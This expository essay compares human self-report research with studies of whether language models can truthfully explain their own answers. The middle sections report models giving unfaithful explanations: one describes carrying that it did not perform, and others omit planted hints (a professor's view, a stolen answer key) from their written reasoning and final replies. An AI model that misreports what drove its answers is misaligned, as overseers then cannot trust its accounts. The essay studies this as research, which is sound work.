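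Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly lead someone to make such a choice, not by remembering how they made it. If so, a stranger should be able to guess their explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on a fictitious job applicant. The researchers varied five facts in the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during her interview. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence their own ratings. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

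| Quality | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers correctly reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, but outsiders guessed just as accurately. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This is a good standard because it distinguishes knowledge of one's own mind from general knowledge of how people think.

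The experiment is weaker than it looks from its table. Each correlation compares averages for only five facts, so a measured value of −0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.8. The averages also hide differences between readers. If the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less, and all of them knew it, the average effect and the average report would both be zero. Early critics also objected to the statistics. They reanalysed this experiment and found clear evidence that readers had some access to their own thinking.

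Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they had mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, raises the more basic objection that the psychological causes of a decision are separate from the process of deciding, and that only the process is open to introspection. A shopper might have correctly reported that the last pair felt finer without knowing that its position made it feel that way. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know whether her photograph affected a hiring decision, because she is asking about a psychological cause.

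### Defending a choice one did not make

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, remark that Nisbett and Wilson's article was cited everywhere but that no research programme had continued it. Their own method can detect when an individual gives reasons for a choice they didn't make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

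People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when everything they said afterwards is counted. Swaps between faces that looked quite different were no easier to notice. Judges who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some participants praised a feature that only the wrong face had, which cannot have been why they chose the other one. But some gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the picture looked solemn, so the real reasons had not always disappeared.

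The researchers call this "choice blindness". They later found it with jam and tea too, where shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

The participants may have noticed the swap but been too polite or too puzzled to say so. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility by measuring people's pupils, which widen in surprise. They had 64 people choose between pictures on a screen and swapped the chosen picture in 8 of 30 trials. Participants often noticed a swap without mentioning it, and their pupils widened at swapped pictures whether or not they reported the swap.

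Grassi and colleagues conclude that people are much less blind to their own choices than the earlier experiments suggested. That seems right, but it is hard to say how much less, because their participants had five seconds to look at the picture before explaining, and the pictures were not swapped by sleight of hand in front of them. Pupils may also widen without the person noticing the swap. But if people did notice, they gave reasons for a choice they knew they had not made, so a fluent explanation would still be poor evidence of what caused the choice.

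### The shovel and the zip

In a few patients, researchers know that the part of the brain producing the explanation never received the relevant information. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite half of the visual field, and usually only the left hemisphere can produce speech, so an experimenter can show a picture to the hemisphere that cannot talk about it.

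In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. He then picked matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The snow had prompted him to choose the shovel, but his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen it. Such patients show that people can give a sensible reason without access to the cause, but they are few and their brains are unusual, so they don't show how often people with intact brains do this.

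People also overestimate how well they can explain things other than themselves. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 things such as zips and can openers. Participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question about the mechanism and read an expert's account, according to *Understanding, fast and shallow*. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower scores. Rozenblit and Keil called this the "illusion of explanatory depth". It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

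Other researchers have found the effect in children and in experts, so it appears robust, but its cause is less clear. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. Someone who zips up a coat every morning may feel that they understand zips. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. People may therefore lower their rating because trying to explain anything makes them more cautious about everything, not just because they have found a gap in their explanation of that device.

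In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues extended this research to politics, reporting that explaining how a policy works made people's views less extreme. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments in 2021, participants again lowered their estimates of how well they understood the policies, but their views stayed as extreme as before.

These results suggest that many of people's causal models are sketches, as Chater and Oaksford argued, and that people cannot tell how incomplete their models are until they have to explain something. The results don't refute Lake and colleagues, who never claimed that these models are complete.

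### When people do know

Nisbett and Wilson grant that people's reports are accurate when the real cause is easy to notice and plausible, and there are few other plausible causes. If a stranger walks up and hits someone, the victim can say why they dislike the stranger. Training helps too. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can say, at least roughly, how much weight they give to different pieces of information, but Nisbett and Wilson suspected that they were just reciting rules they had learned and could have given the same weights before seeing any cases.

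In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people's reports of their thinking are most reliable when they say what is going through their minds during a task, without trying to explain it. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 might say "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two", which shows an observer that they split 17 into 10 and 7. Someone else might say "a hundred and twenty, take away eighteen", which shows that they multiplied 20 by 6 and then corrected. In 2011 Ericsson and two colleagues combined 94 studies and found that thinking aloud in this way made practically no difference to how well people did. Asking people to explain themselves did change their performance, as one would expect if explaining helps people learn.

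Nisbett and Wilson would object that these are intermediate results, not the process itself. They describe an acquaintance who said he had remembered his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname, which was the same. This doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname. Still, in the multiplication example the intermediate results identify the method, and that is enough for most purposes.

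Researchers can now also check people's reports one person at a time. Suppose someone choosing between flats regularly accepts £100 more in rent to save ten minutes of travel. From enough such choices, researchers can calculate how much rent and travel matter to that person and compare the result with what the person says. Morris, Carlson and colleagues did this in five studies, reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They allowed for differences in people's strategies and found that people's reports were fairly accurate on average. The relevant features were in plain view in these tasks, and Nisbett and Wilson would expect people to do well under that condition.

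Experts often have the opposite problem. They get the answer right but can't say how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi said that we can know more than we can tell, a line that Nisbett and Wilson reversed for their title. A favourite example is sexing day-old chicks, which experts take years to master and find very hard to describe. In 1987 Irving Biederman and Maggie Shiffrar worked out which shapes to look for in the most difficult cases and put them on a single page of instructions. After reading it, beginners who had done little better than guess could classify photographs about as well as the experts. So when experts can't describe a cue they use, an outsider who studies their judgements may be able to.

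### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use the evidence on human self-report to argue against some demands for explainable AI. People expect judges to give practical reasons for a decision, such as the risk that a defendant will flee, rather than a record of what happened in their brains. They accept these reasons even though other factors may have driven the decision. A regulator who insists on inspecting an algorithm's inner workings therefore holds it to a higher standard than a judge. This could keep a more accurate system out of use because it lacks a kind of explanation that no person could give either.

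Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they think the explanation should resemble one a person would give, covering which considerations counted and how much, rather than layers and weights. They suspect that critics overestimate how transparent human decisions are. According to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues similarly think that people worry more about algorithms because they mistakenly believe they understand how other people decide.

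Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that even if people and algorithms are equally opaque, they don't necessarily deserve equal trust. The hidden workings of human minds are much the same from person to person, change slowly, and are familiar from long experience. Algorithms differ with their data and goals, and they change fast. A prejudiced official will discriminate in familiar ways, while an algorithm may do so in new ways that nobody thinks to look for. Hill also mentions the fear that a powerful AI might carry out its instructions in a disastrous way that no person would consider.

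Hill's reply is convincing up to a point, and the chest X-ray networks support it. No hospital has needed to check whether its radiologists diagnose pneumonia by recognising which hospital an image came from. But human reasoning can be familiar and still unsafe, and people have long hidden their prejudices behind respectable reasons. The reply justifies asking more of algorithms, but judges still need scrutiny.

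Another reason to look inside software is that engineers can change its design to repair faults, which nobody can do with a judge's brain. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board, after its software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. In everyday terms, the software "believed" that the nose was too high. That is an adequate explanation for practical purposes, but to prevent another crash, engineers had to know that a single faulty sensor could produce this "belief" so that they could change the design.

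### Causes and justifications

Much of this dispute comes from an ambiguity in the word "reason". Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, distinguishes explaining what caused a decision from showing that the decision was correct or trustworthy, which may not involve its causes. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant, saying that she has never managed anyone. The recruiter may be wrong about the cause, which could have been the applicant's accent. But other people can still read her CV, ask whether the job requires managing anyone, and protest if the recruiter then hires an equally inexperienced man.

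People are much better at this kind of justification than at reporting causes. A well-known logic puzzle shows why. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a puzzle of this type in 1998, only 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups. Few people find the right reason alone, but many can recognise it once somebody says it, and they can check it without knowing how that person came up with it. Most real decisions have no such clear answer, so groups will not always improve on individuals this much.

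Giving a reason can also change a person's later choices and attitudes. When participants in later choice-blindness experiments chose again between the same faces, they tended to pick the one they had been tricked into defending. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues misled people about their own answers to political questions. The participants' attitudes were still shifted a week later, especially if they had given reasons for the false answers. Some philosophers call this "mindshaping". People who state a reason commit themselves to acting on it, and others criticise them if they don't. LIME, the method that showed students the snow behind the husky, does not change how the classifier treats the next photograph.

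This commitment doesn't help an applicant the recruiter has already rejected. It also doesn't stop a recruiter who always finds a respectable reason to reject people with the wrong accent. Each reason might hold up when that one case is checked, and only comparing many decisions would reveal the pattern, just as Nisbett and Wilson needed 52 shoppers to detect the effect of position.

One way to close the gap between cause and justification is to build machines that decide in steps people can follow. Patrzyk, Link and Marewski (2017), in *Human-like machines*, proposed this in a commentary on Lake and colleagues' critique. They recommend "fast-and-frugal trees", which ask one simple question at a time and stop as soon as an answer settles the matter. Lee Green and David Mehr designed one for emergency patients who might be having a heart attack:

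> If a particular part of the heart tracing has changed, the patient goes to coronary care. If it hasn't, and chest pain isn't the main complaint, the patient gets an ordinary bed. The remaining patients go to coronary care if they have any of a few other warning signs, and otherwise get an ordinary bed.

If a computer makes its decision with this tree, "because the heart tracing had changed" is both the cause of the decision and a justification that a doctor can dispute. A readable rule can still be wrong, as the asthma rule was, but doctors caught that error because they could read the rule.

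Patrzyk and colleagues also want the steps to be the ones people actually use, since people judge each other by how they decide as well as by what they decide. A sheriff and a contract killer may both want a man dead, but an onlooker who knows their roles will call one killing an execution and the other a murder. This part of the proposal is harder to carry out because people are often wrong about their own steps, so a tree that is easy to follow may not match how they think. Nobody has a short tree for recognising a cat from the pixels of a photograph, so the proposal suits tasks where someone has already turned the evidence into a few meaningful facts.

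In another commentary on the critique, Daniel Dennett and Enoch Lambert asked whether machines think like animals or like colleagues. A shepherd learns from experience when to trust a sheepdog and never asks it for reasons. We can ask a colleague for a reason, argue about it, and complain if they ignore it the next time. The experiments on self-report suggest that a colleague can give a reason, defend it, and act on it later without knowing what caused the original decision.

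## Whether language models can say why

Most of the networks that Lake and colleagues criticised could output only a label, a caption or a move in a game, so nobody could ask them for reasons. A language model answers when asked why, usually fluently and confidently. Its answer can be a good justification for the conclusion and still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't identify what actually produced the conclusion.

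### Carrying the one

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, for 36 + 59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

The researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 using two calculations that run side by side, and they found no carrying. One calculation estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get about 92. The other deals only with last digits, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so together the two calculations give 95.

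The estimate settles the tens digit, as carrying does in the method taught at school. This works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85, which is also what people get when they forget to carry, so the model's mistakes alone might not reveal which method it used.

To look inside the model, Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute for part of it out of units called features, many of which respond to something a person can name. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. A feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" should be active for 200 of those sums, spread over the plot in a regular grid, while a feature for "the sum is near 92" should form a diagonal band. They then traced which features contributed to the answer 95. They repeated this for the conversation in which the model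 described carrying, and found that the same features contributed.

Tracing the substitute gives only a hypothesis about the real model, which one can test by changing a feature in the real model. Lindsey and colleagues ran such a test on a list of references, where the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the model needed 36 + 59 again, and the same last-digit feature was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature to add. However, the researchers say the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

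They attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but to do sums through whatever changes to its weights reduced the loss. Nothing in that process made its explanation match its method. Similarly, a person who works out 36 + 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1 may well describe the school method of carrying when a child asks how to do it.

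The model's explanation justifies its answer, since anyone can follow it and confirm that the sum is 95, but it misdescribes how the model got that answer and could mislead people about when the model will fail. Someone who carries works from the right and can add four numbers by the same method as two. A language model usually writes a number from the left, so it must determine whether there will be a carry before it has written the digits that produce it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that models use a shortcut, looking only one digit ahead.

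With two numbers, looking one digit ahead is nearly always enough to tell whether a 1 will carry. If the digits in the next column add up to 8 or less, nothing carries, and if they add up to 10 or more, a 1 does. The carry is uncertain only when they add up to 9, which happens for one pair of digits in ten. With four numbers, the next column can receive a carry of up to 3, so what it passes on is uncertain whenever its own digits add up to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9, which happens three times in ten. Baeumel and colleagues found that the shortcut works fairly well for two numbers but fails for several, which nobody who believed the story about carrying would have expected.

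Other models may add in stranger ways. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, studied three mid-sized models that represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by rotating the helix, much as moving nine steps forward from 6 on a dial numbered 0 to 9 lands on 5.

### Reasons written before the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its sum after giving the answer, so the explanation cannot have helped produce the answer. Many models now write out their reasoning first, in what researchers call a chain of thought. A language model computes each token from all the text so far, so if it writes "6 + 9 = 15", that line becomes part of the input to every later token. Writing out reasoning first resembles thinking aloud, the kind of report that Ericsson and Simon considered most reliable in people.

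Even so, a model's written reasoning can influence its answer and still leave out what caused that answer. Suppose a model answers a question with four options, and on its own it writes an argument for B seven times in ten and for C once in ten. When the prompt also says that a professor favours C, the model writes an argument for C six times in ten. Each time, it picks the option its argument supports. Replacing the argument with one for another option would change the answer, so the argument determines the answer. But the professor's opinion accounts for five of those six arguments for C, and it need not appear in any of them. Every token the model writes depends on the prompt, so the opinion can affect which facts the model brings up. It can also affect the final choice directly, because the prompt is still part of the input when the model gives its answer.

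Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to prevent a model from leaving out some of what influenced it. Such training favours reasoning that leads to correct answers, and listing every influence would not raise the score.

Turpin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2023 by planting biases in prompts. For example, they attributed an answer to an expert or made the positions of the correct answers in the worked examples follow a pattern, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their written reasoning did not mention the bias. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted errors into it. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), models could still reach the correct answer, which suggests that the written reasoning sometimes contributes little to it.

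Those models had no special training in reasoning, but in 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two that did. They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, picked out the cases where the hint changed the answer, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so brevity does not explain the omission. When training rewards led models to exploit hints more, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

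### Twelve models in 2026

Young repeated the test in 2026 with 498 questions on twelve reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each written hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to that answer in 10,276 of 29,880 attempts, or about a third. Young then used two methods to measure how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor", and three other models judged the unclear cases.

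| What the hint claimed | Switched answers | Acknowledged, judged by Claude, % | Acknowledged, by word search and three models, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| It is in the question's hidden data | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The grading program expects it | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
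| All five | 10,276 | 69.7 | 82.6 |

By Claude's judgement, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not reliably better. These rates are much higher than the 25% and 39% of the year before, but that doesn't prove models have improved. DeepSeek-R1 itself went from 39% in Chen and colleagues' test to 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit this time, that the judge counted more kinds of statement as an acknowledgement, and that DeepSeek may have updated the model.

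The professor's opinion has one of the lowest rates in one column and the highest in the other, which shows how much the rate depends on the definition of acknowledgement. A model can write that a professor favours C and then present its own argument for C as the reason for its answer. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge who asks whether the reasoning depended on the professor may not.

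Some of the omissions may also occur because the hint did not affect the answer. A model that is unsure can switch answers for no particular reason, and if it lands on the hinted answer, the test counts the hint as the cause. One condition in Young's experiment allows a rough estimate of how often this happens. It had no written hint. Young only moved a wrong answer to the top of the list, and the models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 attempts. If equally many switched by accident when told that they had given the answer before, 186 of the 650 cases in the top row would be accidental, and 35.5% would be too low.

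Most users read only the final reply, which many products show separately from the reasoning. Young's simplest word search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young describes this as systematic suppression. However, the prompt asked only for a choice of answer, so a short reply that omits the hint is not evidence of suppression. Still, the reply is a worse guide than the reasoning to what influenced the answer.

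Planted hints are arguably artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines ordinary questions. A model's stated reasoning may not be faithful if, for example, the model gives the same answer when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason did this less than others, but were still not entirely faithful.

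Other evidence suggests that the influence is present before the reasoning starts. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work in which Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict from a model's internal values whether it would use a hint. Before the model had written a word, the probes predicted this as well as another language model that read the complete reasoning, and they did better than that model once the reasoning was finished.

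Written reasoning still has some value, because some problems take too many steps for a model to solve without writing down intermediate results in some form. It is a better guide to those steps than to what made the model choose one approach over another.

### Detecting planted concepts

Researchers can't check whether a model reports its internal state correctly unless they know what that state is. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this by creating the state. Lindsey recorded a model's internal values just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average of the values for other words. The remainder roughly represents the concept of bread. In another conversation, Lindsey added this remainder to the model's internal values, told the model that researchers might plant thoughts, and asked whether it noticed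 one.

When Lindsey planted a concept in Claude Opus 4.1 at the best layer and strength, the model detected and correctly named it in about 20% of trials. None of the commercial models Lindsey tested gave a false alarm in 100 trials with nothing planted. With so few trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%, which is still far below 20%. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a planted concept before naming it, since otherwise it could have noticed the word in its own output. Planting concepts did not make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so its reports were not just the result of a general tendency to say yes.

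The ability is real but unreliable. The model failed in four trials out of five even though it was told what to look for. When it was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. Models also add details that may be invented. After Lindsey planted a pattern taken from text in capital letters, the model correctly connected it with shouting but also called it "overly intense", which nobody could verify.

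Later studies found that models can detect planted concepts better than their first answers suggested. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts, and attribute the ability largely to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied that anyone had planted a concept, although its internal values showed clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. Accurate information about how such introspection might work raised the model's sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the information. Training also helped in *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), where a model with seven billion weights learned to report planted concepts,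 including ones absent from its training.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the ones on choice blindness in people. Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into a model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models normally called it an accident. But when Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the model's internal values from before the reply, Opus 4.1 apologised less often and instead accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Planting the concept after the word did not have this effect, so the model must have been using some trace of its earlier state to judge what it had intended. That is the right kind of evidence for such a judgement, even though the reason the model gave was false.

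### Reporting learned preferences

Noticing a strong, artificial disturbance is very different from explaining a decision. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to testing whether models can explain their decisions, using a design much like the one Morris and colleagues used on people choosing between flats. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. "Macbeth", for example, chose between flats that differed in five respects, such as ceiling height and floor area. They gave each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for each respect. With a weight of 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, Macbeth would prefer small flats with high ceilings.

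They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and calculated the models' actual weights from those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature. The table gives the correlations between the reported weights and the calculated ones.

| Model's training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
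|---|---|---|
| None on the characters' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| On the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| On the choices, then on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. For the bottom row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half, so the models could not repeat numbers they had seen. This training also improved the models' reports about preferences they already had.

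Nisbett and Wilson tested whether people's reports were more accurate than outsiders' guesses. Here the outsiders were the models without the training, which could hardly guess the weights because the weights were random. By this standard, the trained models did better than the people who rated the job applicant. But the comparison is a little too easy, because these outsiders had never seen the characters choose. Learning from the choices may have taught the models to describe Macbeth's tastes as well as to imitate him. They could then describe the tastes correctly without examining how they make a choice. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect at all.

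### Training a model to explain itself

A fairer outsider would be a different model given the same training in explanation. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. Their target was Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights. They trained a copy of it and several other models to describe what goes on inside the target, using answers from existing research tools as the standard.

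In one task, the explainer received a pattern of the target's internal values and had to say what kind of text produces it. If the pattern appears at "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". The table gives two scores, each with a maximum of 100. One measures how well the explainer's descriptions of new features agree with reference descriptions. The other measures how well its descriptions predict where complete internal states will occur. The explainer was not trained on this kind of pattern.

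| Explainer | Agreement on new features | Prediction for complete states |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the target | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, the target's predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, from another company | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| The target with no training in explanation | 40.1 | 43.3 |

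The copy did better than the larger model and much better than the one from another company, especially on complete states. The predecessor did just as well as the copy. Li and colleagues take the copy's advantage as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings, but the predecessor's result suggests that the advantage comes less from introspection than from representing things in the same way as the target, which a close relative can also do.

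Li and colleagues also trained models to predict whether the target's answer would change if someone deleted part of the prompt, such as a line reading "Hint: B". The written reasoning in Chen's and Young's tests often left out this kind of influence. Models that explained themselves again had an advantage. The training can only make a model agree with the research tools, so its explanations will repeat any errors the tools make. When the tools are right, however, a trained model can save a lot of work. The copy needed less than a hundredth of the training data to match the method that looks up the most similar known feature.

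### Proofs as reasons

Sometimes it doesn't matter whether a reason is faithful, because anyone can check it. Carrying the one is in effect a short proof that 36 + 59 = 95, and it is valid no matter who wrote it or how they got the answer. In 2026 AI systems produced proofs of famous open problems, many of them written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

In November the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in the late 2000s. It concerns yes-or-no questions about a long random string of 0s and 1s, which a computer can answer by reading bits of the string. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot answer such questions with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary one, except on a small fraction of strings.

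The probability that a quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in the bits. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example:

> f = 0.1 + 0.5·x4 + 0.2·x1·x2 + 0.1·x3

The influence of a bit is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. It is 0.25 for x4 and 0.01 for x3. It is 0.02 each for x1 and x2, because each matters only when the other is 1. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that every such polynomial has a bit with substantial influence, unless the polynomial hardly varies. The conjectured minimum influence depends on how much the polynomial varies and on its degree, but not on the number of bits.

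If so, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, then the most influential of those left, and so on until the rest hardly matter. In the example, reading x4 is enough to tell whether f lies between 0.1 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.9. Here mathematics explains something about the world. The quantum computer has no exponential advantage on these questions because a few influential bits always determine most of the answer.

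In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he does not yet understand the proof but believes it because Lean has checked it and human experts have understood it. The Lean check is enough to establish that the conjecture is true, but the proof became an explanation people can use only through the experts' reading. Four of them rewrote it for other readers, with some help from Anthropic's public models, in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). They organised it around four main steps, related each to earlier work, and accepted a weaker numerical result than the original to make the ideas easier to see.

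Even the clearest proof does not show how someone found it, and human mathematicians usually leave their failed attempts out of their papers. PSI reports that its system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day and later improved the result twice. PSI also names earlier mathematicians whose ideas the proof builds on. But Aaronson does not know how much PSI's own software contributed and how much came from the model. The proof cannot settle this, since it would be equally valid if the system had found it by insight, by luck or after millions of failed attempts.

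In mathematics this omission does little harm, because a valid proof settles the question. In a diagnosis it can do harm. If a model rated a pneumonia patient's risk as low because the patient had asthma, but its explanation gave some other sensible reason, a doctor who checked that reason would find nothing wrong, and the model would go on to underestimate the risk to the next patient with asthma.

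### Proofs that nobody has understood

Blanc and colleagues finished their exposition within days of the announcement, but most AI proofs have not had such readers. In October, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people seemed to have understood almost none of the 372 results OpenAI had released the day before. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent years trying to prove. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one central construction achieved, it had to piece the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

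Levent Alpöge's AI-produced proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take about 200 days. Like the complete trace of a large network's arithmetic, it is too long to give a reader any understanding. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) predicts that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves, which will probably take years.

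Sometimes even the people who submit a proof do not understand it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 partly for this reason. In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC's programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier for people to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The committee expects that such authors could not explain their results well, answer questions about them or say what to try next. These abilities are reasonable tests of understanding, and submitting a correct proof does not show that someone has them.

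The committee therefore requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides but must give the talk themselves. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The public list of submissions shows 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, welcomes the video as a check that at least one author understands the paper, but warns that it could put non-native English speakers at a disadvantage.

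The committee also suggests that every paper include a paragraph on how its authors used AI. They can record which model they used and what they asked it to do, but not why the model tried one idea rather than another, because they don't know. They could ask the model, but then they would have to find out whether its answer was faithful.

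## Reading the reasons from inside the network

A doctor who cannot rely on a model's account of its diagnosis might hope to find the real reasons by examining the network. The complete trace of one answer is too long to follow, so researchers in the field, called mechanistic interpretability, need larger units of description that people can understand and that match what the network does.

### Find, trace, change

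Researchers usually find the features that a network's internal values represent, such as "this is about Texas", trace how they combine, and then change one feature to check that the output changes as predicted.

Lindsey and colleagues, who used this method to study addition, also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their tracing suggested that the model inferred Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, though Dallas also influenced the answer directly. To test whether the answer depended on the middle step, they replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model's answer changed to Sacramento.

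The experiment supports a prediction about cases nobody has tried, which a list of important words in the prompt would not.

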